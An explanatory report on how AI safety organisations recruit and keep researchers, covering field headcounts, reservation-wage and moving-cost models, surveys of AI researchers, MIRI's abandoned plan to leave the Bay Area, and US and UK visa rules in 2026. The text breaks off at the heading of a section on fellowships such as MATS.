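# Recruiting and keeping AI safety researchers: pay, place, mission and working conditions

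## What makes a researcher accept or refuse a safety job

AI safety work is research, engineering, evaluation or policy work whose main aim is to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Examples include testing whether a new model can help an attacker break into a computer network, studying what goes on inside a neural network, building safeguards for systems that may not do what their operators intend, and drafting rules for AI developers. Many people with the skills for this work could instead make AI systems more capable, often for more pay. To hire them, a safety organisation has to offer enough money, but they also consider the city, the purpose of the work and the daily conditions, and may accept a job that is worse in one of these respects if it is better in another.

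Very little research measures how safety researchers trade off pay, place, mission and working conditions. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews, job advertisements and press reports, and some of the better-designed studies cover other occupations. Labour economics offers a simple way to set out the decision, which makes it easier to see how much a given piece of evidence can show.

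### Who employs safety researchers, and how many there are

Some safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at independent nonprofits like METR, which measures what AI systems can do, or in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Others work for newer government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both created in 2023, and the European Commission's AI Office, created in 2024.

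According to the fullest public headcount, from September 2025, the field had roughly 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is one full-time job's worth of work) in technical safety and another 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The same analyst's figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

These headcounts are informed guesses. The analyst used web searches and an AI research tool to find about 70 technical safety organisations and just under 50 non-technical ones. He then estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. On the technical list, he put Anthropic at 40 FTEs, METR at 31, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15. He put the UK AI Security Institute at 50 on the technical list and 25 on the non-technical one.

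The count leaves out people who do safety research outside organisations that use the label, which is common in universities, and lab employees who spend only part of their time on it. It also omits most Chinese groups. Insiders disputed some of the entries. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, but a member of the centre put the number nearer 18. Other entries are too high. The list gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work dealt with the relevant risks. Overall, the total is probably too low. One reader noticed that each new edition had raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that if the pattern held, the true current number would be 50 to 100 per cent higher.

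The growth figures need more caution than the totals. The 2022 and 2025 counts imply that non-technical staff grew by about 70 per cent a year, but the 2025 analysis, which reconstructs the history of each organisation on its list, gives about 30 per cent. Much of the apparent fivefold rise must therefore come from listing more organisations. For technical staff, the reconstruction gives 21 per cent a year. That may be too low, because the method assumes that every organisation has always had its present size, which inflates the early years. No later count of the same scope seems to have appeared. Extrapolating the fitted rates to autumn 2026 gives about 725 technical and 650 non-technical FTEs, but nobody has checked these figures against actual staff lists.

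Even if the true number is double, this is a tiny labour market. An employer that wanted 50 more technical researchers would need the equivalent of 8 per cent of everyone on the 2025 list. It can hire them from other safety organisations, which doesn't enlarge the field, or persuade people to leave other kinds of work. The pay it has to offer depends on what the recruits would be giving up.

### The reservation wage

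Economists call the lowest pay at which a person would accept a particular job in a particular place that person's reservation wage. For a job that requires a move, a simple version is

w* = P × (w0 + M/T − d)

Here w* is the reservation wage and w0 is pay in the best alternative job. P is the price level of the new place relative to the old one, so P = 1.2 means prices are 20 per cent higher. M is the relocation cost in money terms, including moving expenses, a partner's lost work, visa risk and distance from family and friends. T is the number of years the person expects to stay in the job. The last term, d, is how much more the person values the job's mission and conditions than those of the alternative, in money per year.

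The formula comes from comparing a year in the new job with a year of staying at home. A salary of w in the new city buys what w/P would buy at home. The new job also brings d, and the move costs M/T a year when spread over the length of the stay. The researcher accepts if w/P + d − M/T is at least w0, and solving for w gives the formula.

In an invented example that ignores tax and interest, an engineer can earn 200,000 where she lives now, and a safety organisation offers her a post in a city that is 20 per cent more expensive. Moving would cost her 60,000 in total, and she values the new job's purpose and conditions at 50,000 a year more than those of her alternative. If she expects to stay three years, the move costs 20,000 a year. Her reservation wage, the lowest salary she would accept, is then 200,000 plus 20,000 minus 50,000, raised by 20 per cent for the higher prices, which comes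 to 204,000. If the contract lasts only one year, the whole 60,000 falls in that year and her reservation wage is 252,000.

| Expected stay | Relocation cost per year | Reservation wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60,000 | 252,000 |
| 2 years | 30,000 | 216,000 |
| 3 years | 20,000 | 204,000 |
| 5 years | 12,000 | 194,400 |
| 10 years | 6,000 | 187,200 |

The job is the same in every row, but shorter contracts need higher pay because the researcher has fewer years to earn back the fixed cost of moving. Extending a short contract saves the employer the most. Going from one year to two saves 36,000 a year in salary, while going from five to ten saves about 7,000.

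The table favours the one-year contract because it assumes that the engineer moves only once. If no one else in the city would employ her afterwards and she has to move home at the same cost, M doubles and she needs 324,000. In a hub, meaning a city with many safety organisations and researchers (chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London), she could hope to find her next job in the same city, and would reasonably spread the cost of the move over that job too.

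An employer can also reduce the moving cost M directly. If it pays her the full 60,000 on arrival, her reservation wage w* drops to 180,000, whatever the length of the contract. In practice, a relocation payment covers flights, deposits and visa fees much better than it covers a partner's interrupted career. Letting her stay where she is and work remotely lowers w* further, to 150,000, because she doesn't have to move or face different prices.

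There is some evidence that employers use remote work to attract AI staff. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, analysed about ten million US online vacancies from 2018 to 2025 and found that postings asking for AI skills advertised remote work more often than comparable postings did. The gap was largest among small and medium-sized firms. The data cover all kinds of AI jobs and include only what employers chose to advertise, so the finding concerns recruiting tactics in the wider market from which safety organisations hire.

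When no move is involved, the formula simplifies to w* = w0 − d. Here d is what economists call a compensating differential, the extra pay a person needs to accept a job's drawbacks or the pay they give up for its attractions. More of one thing a job offers, including pay, can make up for less of another.

For safety jobs, a large part of d may be mission motivation, the value a person places on an organisation's purpose, apart from pay and conditions. The rest comes from freedom to choose one's research, hours, colleagues, computing resources, job security and so on. d can easily be negative. Suppose the engineer in the example believed that her prospective employer was making the world more dangerous, and disliked this enough to put d at minus 50,000. She would want 324,000 for the three-year job instead of 204,000. Two equally qualified people can differ by that much over the same offer,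 and an employer could not tell this from their CVs.

The other terms are also hard to estimate. Pay in the alternative job, w0, has to include more than salary. Castaneda and colleagues cite figures for 2020 in which employer-paid benefits for the median US worker were worth close to half of wages, and at a frontier lab the main item may be shares whose future value nobody knows. T is a forecast, and a researcher who doubts that a nonprofit's funding will last will use a smaller number than the one in the contract. Higher pay can't overcome some obstacles, such as the citizenship or security clearance requirements of certain government posts.

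A hub makes a researcher easier to recruit but also easier to lose, because she can count on finding a second job there. Once the engineer has arrived, the 60,000 is gone whether she stays or leaves, and a rival in the same city can hire her without asking her to move again. Prices are the same at both jobs, so her choice depends on how they differ in pay, mission and conditions.

### What scientists give up to do science

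Payslips don't show d. Estimating it by comparing pay at employers that offer some attraction with pay at employers that don't tends to fail, because more able people get better offers in every respect.

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether researchers accept lower pay from employers that let them pursue and publish their own science. Many scientists receive several offers before taking a job, and Stern collected these offers from postdoctoral biologists. He compared offers made to the same person, which holds constant that person's ability as employers saw it, a method known as researcher fixed effects.

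Suppose a strong biologist has two offers, 90,000 from a firm where she could publish and 100,000 from one where she could not. A weaker biologist has a single offer of 75,000, from a firm that does not allow publishing. The strong biologist, the only one with a choice, would have to give up 10,000 a year to publish. Averaging across jobs hides this pay cut, because the job that allows publishing pays 90,000 while the other two pay an average of 87,500.

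Stern compared the offers each researcher received and found that the more science-oriented ones tended to pay less. This held when he left out academic offers, so it does not merely reflect universities paying less than companies. The result depended critically on including researcher fixed effects, so an ordinary comparison of salaries across employers would have missed it.

This is good evidence that highly trained researchers will accept lower pay for something they value in the work, and it comes from real job offers, which people tend to consider more carefully than survey questions. It does not give a value of d for safety researchers. Safety jobs often offer either the freedom to do one's own science or the aim of preventing harm, but not both. For example, a government evaluator may believe strongly in the purpose of the work but be unable to publish much of it, while a frontier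 lab may offer interesting research to someone who has doubts about the company. Biologists who have stayed in research through a doctorate and a postdoctoral post have also shown an unusual taste for it. Finally, a machine learning engineer choosing between a nonprofit and a frontier lab may face a far wider pay gap than a biologist with two job offers, and people who would accept a modest pay cut may refuse a very large one.

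### What it costs to move

The best-known estimate of M, the cost of moving, is about $312,000 in 2010 dollars for the average mover. *The Effect of Expected Income on Individual Migration Decisions* (Kennan and Walker, 2011) models people who repeatedly choose where to live over their lives, from many possible locations, with expected income as the main economic influence. Kennan and Walker fitted the model to data on white men with a high-school education from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same Americans over many years. They found that income prospects substantially influenced moves between states.

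The $312,000 is inferred from how rarely people move, rather than from actual moving expenses. If men stay put when they could earn a good deal more elsewhere, the model needs a large moving cost to explain it. The figure also leaves out what the model calls payoff shocks, which are changes in personal circumstances, such as a sick parent or a new relationship, that make a place more or less attractive at a particular moment. People usually move when these shocks favour moving. Howard (2024), in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models*, points out that if the shocks count as part of the cost, the average becomes negative, meaning that those who moved were on balance glad to go. The $312,000 is closer to what someone would have to be paid to move when nothing in their life gives them a reason to.

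Howard goes on to show that the size of such estimates depends heavily on how the economist sets up the model. In the standard version, and with migration flows in a steady state,

average moving cost = (H − I) / (m × μ)

where m is the share of people who move in each period and μ measures how strongly migration responds to pay. H is the average Shannon entropy of a person's next location, a measure of how hard it is to predict where that person will live next. I is the surprise in learning that the person stayed put, which is small because most people do. The estimated cost is therefore largely a measure of how badly the model predicts individual moves. Adding information about people, such as their birthplace, improves the predictions and brings the cost down.

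Howard illustrates the point with two deliberately unrealistic maps of the United States. On the first, every house is a separate region, and the average moving cost is 7.2/μ or more. On the second, even-numbered houses form one region and odd-numbered houses form another, and the cost is about 1.3/μ. Moving house is equally hard on both maps, yet the first estimate is more than five times as large. Howard says the problem mostly does not affect what these models predict about the response to a change in local wages. It matters for anyone who wants to use the model's dollar figure as M.

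Asking people directly produces a much smaller number. In *Understanding migration aversion using elicited counterfactual choice probabilities*, Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2022) asked respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations how likely they were to choose each of a set of hypothetical places. They used the answers to work out what people would pay for particular features of a place and to avoid moving at all. Howard gives the average moving cost as $54,000, though people differed widely. An earlier version, Koşar and colleagues' 2019 discussion paper, lists the main influences as income, closeness to family and friends, the neighbours' shared norms and values, and the monetary and psychological costs of moving.

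In the invented example, ignoring inflation, the engineer would take the three-year job for 201,600 if M is 54,000, the lower estimate. If M is 312,000, she would want 304,800 for the same job and 554,400 for a one-year contract. An organisation that believed the higher estimate would have little reason to recruit outside its own city.

The lower figure seems the more plausible starting point for safety researchers, though neither study sampled anyone like them. Men who left education after high school in the United States have different careers from people with doctorates in machine learning, many of whom have already moved for a degree or two and have friends in several cities. That should make M smaller. But safety researchers often have to move to another country, where their visa may depend on their employer and their partner may not be allowed to work. Moves between American states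 don't involve these difficulties, which could make M larger for safety researchers. Surveys that ask AI researchers where they would be willing to live are more directly relevant, although what people say they would do is weaker evidence than an actual move.

### Why current staff are a poor guide to the next recruit

A nonprofit that fills its posts while paying well below the market would usually be wrong to conclude that safety researchers don't care much about money, because the people who accept low pay are the ones most willing to give up income to do safety work.

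Suppose 100 qualified people could each earn 200,000 a year elsewhere and would not have to move. Ten of them value the nonprofit's mission and conditions at 100,000 a year, 20 at 80,000 and 30 at 50,000. The other 40 place no value on them. The number willing to work there depends on pay as follows.

| Salary offered | People willing to accept |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 120,000 | 30 |
| 150,000 | 60 |
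| 200,000 | 100 |

At 120,000 the organisation can hire up to 30 people, who on average value its mission and conditions at about 87,000 a year, compared with 41,000 across all 100. A survey would find these staff deeply committed and quite content with their pay, and they could all be answering honestly. The thirty-first recruit would still need a salary of 150,000, and hiring them would cost the organisation more than that if it then had to raise everyone else's pay to match.

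The table also shows why a single figure for the elasticity of labour supply can mislead. Elasticity is the percentage rise in the number of people willing to take a job when its pay rises by one per cent. Raising pay from 120,000 to 150,000, or 25 per cent, doubles the number of willing people, an elasticity of 4. Raising it from 150,000 to 200,000, or a third, adds two thirds more people, an elasticity of 2. A raise from 120,000 to 140,000 would attract nobody new, and a manager who tried it might conclude that pay made no difference. Real preferences change more smoothly with pay, but elasticity can still vary a good deal with the starting salary.

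This kind of sorting is well known outside AI. Reviewing earlier research, Castaneda and colleagues note that workers will accept lower wages in exchange for benefits, differ in how much they value those benefits, and end up in the jobs whose benefits they value most.

The same review gives a reason to distrust comparisons between high-paying and low-paying employers. More productive firms can afford both higher wages and better conditions, so the best-paid jobs are often not the least pleasant, as they would be if pay and attractions were simple substitutes. In US data, the firms that pay more also provide more amenities. In Danish survey data, however, workers at higher-paying firms reported better perks and more flexibility, but also more risk of layoffs, a faster pace and more stress, and on balance the non-pay side of their jobs was slightly less valuable. If a frontier lab has high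 salaries and an appealing mission, that is not evidence that its staff would refuse to give up pay for the mission, because the lab may simply be able to offer both.

An accepted salary shows only that the researcher's reservation wage, the lowest pay they would take for the job, is no higher than that, and it might be much lower. If they refuse, their reservation wage must be above the offer, and we learn more when they accept a different offer instead. That is why Stern's sets of competing offers were so useful. The equivalent for safety jobs would be a record of who declined, what they would have earned and where they went. Recruiters have some of this information, but most of what reaches the public comes from people who accepted.

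## Where AI researchers will live, and MIRI's attempt to leave the Bay Area

In late 2019, two overlapping research teams asked AI researchers where they would consider living and what mattered to them in a job. No comparable survey of safety researchers seems to exist, so this section uses the AI researchers' answers as a proxy, with some adjustments.

### Two surveys of AI researchers

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed the survey in September and October 2019. They worked or studied in 27 countries, but 209 lived in the United States and 54 in the United Kingdom, and no other country had more than 25.

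The researchers asked each person which of ten countries they had a greater than 25 per cent chance of moving to for work or study within three years. They also asked what would matter in that decision, and what the serious obstacles to good AI research were in the country where the person lived.

| Country | People elsewhere who might move there | Residents who chose no other country | Residents who called visas a serious problem |
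|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 37% | 69% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 14–17% | 44% |
| Canada | 28% | 14–17% | 29% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 14–17% | 10–18% |
| France | 16% | 21% | 10–18% |

Of the sample, 78 per cent either lived in the United States or thought they might move there. The country also had the broadest appeal, since more than half of respondents living elsewhere would consider moving there, wherever they had taken their first degree. China, by contrast, appealed most to people who had studied there as undergraduates, 53 per cent of whom thought they might move there.

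If everyone who chose the United States had a 25 per cent chance of moving there, only about 15 per cent of respondents living elsewhere would do so within three years. Respondents could also choose several countries, though they were unlikely to move to all of them. The ranking of countries is therefore more useful than the percentages.

Asked which of six factors might affect a move, 91 per cent of respondents chose professional opportunities, 79 per cent lifestyle and culture, 66 per cent the political climate and 60 per cent personal relations in the new country. Ease of immigration mattered to 47 per cent, and immigration difficulties in their present country to 24 per cent. Pay and the cost of living were not separate options, and people could tick as many factors as they liked. An employer can't work out from the answers how much extra salary would make up for a worse political climate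 or a greater distance from friends.

The visa figures in the table are a poor guide to personal experience, because respondents were judging a problem for their country's research as a whole. The British and Canadian figures also come from only 54 and 22 people, so sampling error alone could shift them by about 13 and 19 percentage points. Respondents who had taken their first degree abroad, and so were probably not citizens, provide better evidence of personal experience. Of those living in the United States, 40 per cent counted their current immigration difficulties as a factor in whether to move, compared with 31 per cent in Canada, 21 per cent in the United Kingdom and 14 per cent in Switzerland.

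The other survey, *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020), came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers found email addresses for 2,325 people who had written AI-related dissertations at top-ranked US universities between 2014 and 2018, and 254 (11 per cent) responded. Of the respondents, 146 were US citizens and 108 were not. Overall, 83 per cent worked in the United States.

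Between 64 and 70 per cent of these graduates rated each of four things as extremely important in an ideal job: room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical challenges and the freedom to pursue their own research. About half said the same of location, salary and social impact. When asked to name up to five considerations that had mattered most in choosing their first job after the doctorate, 63 per cent named location, while social impact mattered less than it had for an ideal job. The two questions had different formats, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people give more weight to social impact when they imagine a job than when they choose one.

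Among graduates working in the United States, 61 per cent of international graduates and 41 per cent of citizens named salary as a main consideration. Immigration was named by 44 per cent of international graduates and no citizens. Citizens were much more likely to mention being near family and friends (43 against 12 per cent), but the international graduates who most wanted to be near home had probably already left. Zwetsloot and colleagues report another analysis by the Georgetown team, which found that graduates who left the country most often cited job opportunities (58 per cent) and family and friends abroad (57 per cent). A third cited the US immigration system.

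Three quarters of the graduates would consider a job in academia and 68 per cent one at a large company. Only 34 per cent would consider a nonprofit and 31 per cent the government, though these employers do much of the safety work outside companies. Fewer than one in five had ever heard from a recruiter for either a nonprofit or a government job, so unfamiliarity may explain some of this reluctance.

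Both surveys cover AI researchers in general. In 2019 a machine learning specialist could find good employers in Zurich, Montreal or Paris, while safety researchers have far fewer to choose from, mostly in the Bay Area and London. If safety researchers care as much about professional opportunities as other AI researchers do, they should be more drawn to the United States and Britain than the table suggests. They may also accept a move that others would refuse, because the purpose of the job matters more to them.

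The surveys also predate the pandemic and the spread of remote work, the end of free movement between Britain and the EU, and the boom that followed ChatGPT. People's feelings about family, climate and culture change slowly, so the reasons they gave probably still hold. The visa figures are less likely to, since both countries have changed their rules. Fewer than one in five of the people contacted for each survey completed it. Aiken and colleagues found their sample representative by gender, nationality and country of employment, but people with a grievance about immigration may still have been more willing to answer.

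### MIRI's plan to move

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, spent part of 2020 and 2021 deciding whether to leave the Bay Area. Its staff had to consider actual houses, commutes and partners' careers, so the case usefully complements the surveys.

MIRI moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, when it was still the Singularity Institute, according to LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*. The charity evaluator GiveWell completed its move from New York in 2013, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours followed in 2016. Many rationalists, members of a movement concerned with clear reasoning and often with AI risk, also live in the area.

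After the pandemic put MIRI's office out of use in March 2020, many of its researchers moved to fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked together in quarantine groups. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that many found surprisingly large benefits in this and felt that research and coordination went faster. This was one reason MIRI was considering a permanent move. Others included the Bay Area's housing crisis, local government failures, the local culture and the risk that conditions would suddenly get much worse. The timing was also convenient because many staff had already left Berkeley.

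The claim about faster research rests on the researchers' own impressions. MIRI acknowledged that much of the energy of research retreats presumably comes from their novelty, and the same could be true of a few months in the country. The biggest change of direction MIRI linked to the new arrangement was giving up its main research programme, begun in 2017, after the leadership concluded that it had largely failed. Dropping a failing project quickly is valuable, but it left MIRI unsure what it would be doing in a few years.

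By May 2021 MIRI expected to move and hoped to choose a place within about six weeks. A staff member described the plan in *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion* and asked readers for advice. MIRI mainly wanted a place where researchers could think unusually clearly. It was looking for a campus of at least 20 acres, ideally more than 50, surrounded by nature but within driving distance of restaurants and other city conveniences. It also wanted affordable housing, stable taxes, good jobs for partners, and an airport that made visits easy for collaborators and possible recruits.

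After hundreds of hours of searching, MIRI had identified 30 promising parts of the United States but had found a campus it liked in only two. One was near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 people in Washington State between Seattle and Vancouver, where homes cost roughly 40 per cent as much per square foot as in Berkeley. The other was near Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, a little over an hour by train from New York City. MIRI was also interested in Austin, Reno and the part of New Hampshire nearest Boston, but had found no suitable campus there. A few months earlier, its main options had been rural New Hampshire and the Toronto area.

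Many of the objections in the comments on *MIRI location optimization* were about other people, such as partners and potential hires. One reader, who had links to the funder Open Philanthropy but was speaking personally, thought both towns were too far from major cities and would seriously hurt hiring. This reader expected people with working partners to be the hardest to attract, because a couple can find two good jobs much more easily in a large metropolitan area. A reader who had lived in upstate New York warned that an hour's train ride to Grand Central usually means at least an hour and a half to the final destination, and sometimes more than two. Another said that abortion restrictions in Texas would have ruled out Austin for his fiancée, and therefore for him.

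The dark winters near Seattle worried several people. One person who expected to move had severe seasonal depression and put their chance of quitting after the first or second year at about 40 per cent. They had said little about it because they thought they were the only one affected. An employer that asks staff only whether they would agree to move can easily miss this kind of problem, since someone might agree and then leave.

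On 28 June 2021 Blake Borgeson, the board member who led the search, announced that MIRI would stay. The main reason was uncertainty about strategy. MIRI did not want to pay the large initial cost of moving based on a guess about what the organisation would look like in two or five years. In the relocation cost formula, it no longer knew how many years it could spread that cost over. The two favourite locations also looked worse than before. Bellingham seemed isolated as well as dark, and the area around Peekskill had some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the country.

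### Why hubs persist

MIRI's stated reasons for staying had more to do with its own plans than with the appeal of the Bay Area, so its decision doesn't prove that people can't leave hubs. But even with a settled strategy, MIRI would have had trouble persuading others to move with it.

This was the main concern of mingyuan, a pseudonymous MIRI employee giving personal views in *Location discussion takeaways* (2020). mingyuan and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. The Bay Area had at least 400 rationalists, a rough estimate based on 38 shared houses, an assumed five residents in each, and a guess that half the community lived in such houses.

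mingyuan disliked living in the Bay Area and would probably have moved the whole community to Oxford, given a magic wand. Without one, mingyuan recommended that MIRI stay, because moving it risked breaking up the community. Economists call this a coordination problem. Each person's best location depends on where the others go, so everyone may stay in a place that they would all happily leave together.

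A simple model shows how this can happen. Let B be the yearly value to each person of having the whole community in the same city, and suppose that a fraction of the community provides the same fraction of that value. Let R be the yearly saving from living in a cheaper city, and K the cost of moving there, spread over the expected stay. If a share s of the community has already moved, the next person gains by following when

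s > (B − R + K) / 2B

In an invented example, B is 60,000, R is 40,000 and K is 20,000. The table gives the yearly value of each choice, where zero is the value of living in the cheaper city with no community and no moving costs.

| Share already moved | Staying in the hub | Moving to the cheaper city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | −20,000 |
| 10% | 14,000 | −14,000 |
| One third | 0 | 0 |
| Half | −10,000 | 10,000 |
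| Everyone else | −40,000 | 40,000 |

If everyone moved together, each person would have 40,000 a year instead of the present 20,000. The first person to move alone would lose 40,000. Moving makes sense for the next person only after a third of the community has moved, which in a community of 400 means more than 130 people. MIRI had an annual budget of about $7 million and employed far fewer people than that.

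Real people differ in their preferences, which can make a move easier to start. One reader of the MIRI post estimated an 80 per cent chance of moving to Austin or New York if a hub began to form there, because they thought either city would be fun to live in anyway. Their estimate for MIRI's other favourites was somewhat over 50 per cent and depended more on a community forming. Large cities can therefore attract the first few arrivals more easily, but they also tend to be more expensive.

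Another way to break the deadlock is a conditional pledge, in which people promise to move only if enough others sign. The Free State Project, which set out to gather libertarians in New Hampshire, collected 20,000 signatures this way. Signing takes little effort, however, and nobody can easily enforce a promise to move house.

The model also assumes that a small group provides little of the value of a large one. But in 2020, a house full of close colleagues seemed to be enough for many of MIRI's staff, at least for day-to-day research. If so, a whole organisation can move with less loss than the table implies. Attracting recruits is harder, because a hub also gives them other places to work next.

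The Bay Area may also persist as a hub because it is a good place to do this work. It has leading universities and frontier labs, and a programmer who would never consider Bellingham might need little persuasion to move to the Bay Area. On this view, high rents are the price of those advantages, and a cheaper city would not be better for everyone. The MIRI case can't show how much the hub persists because of these advantages and how much because it is hard for people to leave together.

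### What hubs cost, and the alternatives

An employer in a hub must offer salaries that cover local rents. It also loses candidates who won't live far from their parents or can't get a visa, and it may later lose staff for the same reasons. But family ties can also draw people to a hub. *Reflections on AISI*, a farewell post by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, cites family reasons for moving back to the Bay Area, where the researcher planned to start a nonprofit. A partner's career prospects are usually better in a large city, too.

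Concentrating people in one place can also hurt recruiting for the whole field. In a comment on *Location discussion takeaways*, one of the people who revived the LessWrong website argued that the community gets more work done when everyone is in one place, but recruits better when it has healthy groups near every major university. The hub drew the most committed people to Berkeley, which may have weakened the groups in Boston and Seattle that would have found the next recruits.

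Remote work removes the need to choose one city. After dropping its plans to move, MIRI decided to experiment with relying less on its Berkeley base and expected some staff to live elsewhere. In the model, remote work lowers B, the value of being in the same city. If video calls cut B from 60,000 to below 20,000, even the first person to leave would gain.

It is not clear that they do. The same LessWrong developer laid the groundwork for the site's revival while living in Austin, though he flew to gatherings to talk to people in person. The project took firm shape after he moved to the Bay Area, where he and his main collaborator could easily meet the others involved. He was unsure whether video calls would have worked as well.

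Shared offices, such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, house several small organisations. Members of a five-person team get some of the contact with other researchers that they would have at a large lab, and a researcher can change employer and stay in the same office. Most of these offices are in existing hubs, so rents and visas remain a problem.

Boston is an obvious candidate for a new hub because it has MIT, a large technology sector and jobs for partners. mingyuan proposed it as the fallback if California became much worse, for example through longer wildfire seasons or laws hostile to technology companies. Rents are lower than in the Bay Area but taxes are higher, by mingyuan's account, so people already settled in California would have little reason to move.

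The calculation is different for a researcher who already lives in the cheaper city. With the model's invented numbers, moving to the hub would give her company she values at 60,000 a year, but she would pay 40,000 more to live there and 20,000 for the move. She would be no better off, so even a small local group would be enough to keep her at home. A new hub is therefore more likely to grow by keeping local graduates than by attracting people from Berkeley. Prague developed partly in this way. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Bay Area organisation that teaches reasoning skills, ran several workshops a year there and trained Czech instructors. EU citizens could also move to Prague far more easily than to the United States.

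Hiring people where they already live can save the most in countries with low pay. Suppose an engineer's best local alternative pays 80,000 a year, and she values the safety job's mission and conditions at 20,000 a year. She would do the job from home for 60,000. To bring her to a city with twice the prices, at a moving cost of 60,000 spread over three years, the employer would have to pay 160,000 a year. Even if working far from her colleagues cancelled out the 20,000, she would cost only 80,000 at home. The saving shrinks if other foreign companies recruit remotely in her country, because they raise the pay she could get elsewhere. Some work, such as research on a lab's unreleased models, may also be hard to do from abroad for security reasons.

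### Visa rules in late 2026

Many foreign researchers in the United States hold an H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that an employer has to request. Most companies compete for roughly 85,000 new ones a year. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on some new applications. The payment mainly applies to people outside the country who don't already have a valid H-1B, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). A foreign student who changes status inside the United States is exempt. The exemptions listed there depend on the worker's situation, so a small nonprofit would owe as much as a frontier lab for the same recruit.

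The courts have stopped the government from collecting the fee. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Trump extended the requirement for another year in September, but a judge in California blocked it again on 30 September because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedure.

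The government has appealed both decisions. It has meanwhile begun approving some applications without the payment, though others have been slow to gain approval (Hindustan Times, *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*, 2026). The fee was still unenforceable in early December (Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm, *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season*, 2026), but the immigration service intends to collect it from employers if the courts lift their orders (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026).

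In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate $103,265 fee on every H-1B application subject to the annual cap (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). Unlike the $100,000 payment, it would apply to foreign students hired straight out of American universities, so it could affect more AI researchers. The fee would add about $34,400 a year to the cost of a recruit if spread over three years, or about $17,200 a year over the visa's usual six-year limit. The proposal was not in force in early December.

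Any American safety employer can apply for an H-1B, but the law exempts universities, nonprofits affiliated with them and nonprofit research organisations from the cap. A university group such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI can therefore hire at any time of year, and so can an independent safety nonprofit if it qualifies as a research organisation. Frontier labs generally have to enter the lottery. As Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm points out, the proposed $103,265 fee would not apply to applications outside the cap, so it would give exempt employers an unusual advantage over much richer companies.

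Employers that pay well have an advantage in the lottery. Under a rule of December 2025, a job at the highest of four official wage levels gets four entries, and a job at the lowest gets one. If one entry had a 15 per cent chance of success, four would have about 48 per cent. A small company or a non-exempt nonprofit hiring a junior researcher at the lowest level would therefore have a lower chance than a lab hiring a senior one at the highest.

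Minimum pay may also rise. A Labor Department rule reached final review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). As first proposed, the rule would raise the entry-level minimum from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay for the occupation.

Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reports that the White House credits its policies with a fall of nearly 97 per cent in applications for workers who would need to collect their visa abroad. The figure comes from an administration defending its own policy and covers every industry, so it can't show how many safety researchers stayed away. But it suggests that a $100,000 fee changes whom employers try to hire, even when the courts later block it.

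In the United Kingdom, the main route for someone with a job offer is the Skilled Worker visa. The employer needs a sponsor licence from the Home Office, and the job must meet a minimum salary. The government raised the general minimum from £26,200 to £38,700 in April 2024 and to £41,700 in July 2025, with higher minimums for some occupations. A frontier lab's London office can easily pay this, but a small nonprofit may struggle to for a junior post. Researchers with a strong record can instead apply for a Global Talent visa, which requires neither a job offer nor a sponsor and lets them change employers freely. That suits a field of small organisations with uncertain funding, though newcomers with few publications may not qualify.

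Companies, universities and nonprofits can all hold a UK sponsor licence, and the Home Office publishes a register where candidates can look up an employer. A licence doesn't oblige an organisation to sponsor every post, so the job advertisement is a better guide than the register. A visa may not be enough for government work. Some posts at the UK AI Security Institute also require security clearance and a period of residence in the UK, and the EU and US government bodies require many of their staff to work in Brussels and Washington.

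## How fellowships such as MATS feed safety teams, and why posts stay unfilled

Many newcomers first come to Berkeley or London on a fellowship, a temporary, funded programme in which they do safety research under a mentor. The best known is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, which began in late 2021. In August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni and more than 100 mentors. Many similar programmes now exist, and together they may produce as many graduates in 2026 as the whole field has jobs. Yet safety organisations report that they can't find the people they need.

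### From application to first job

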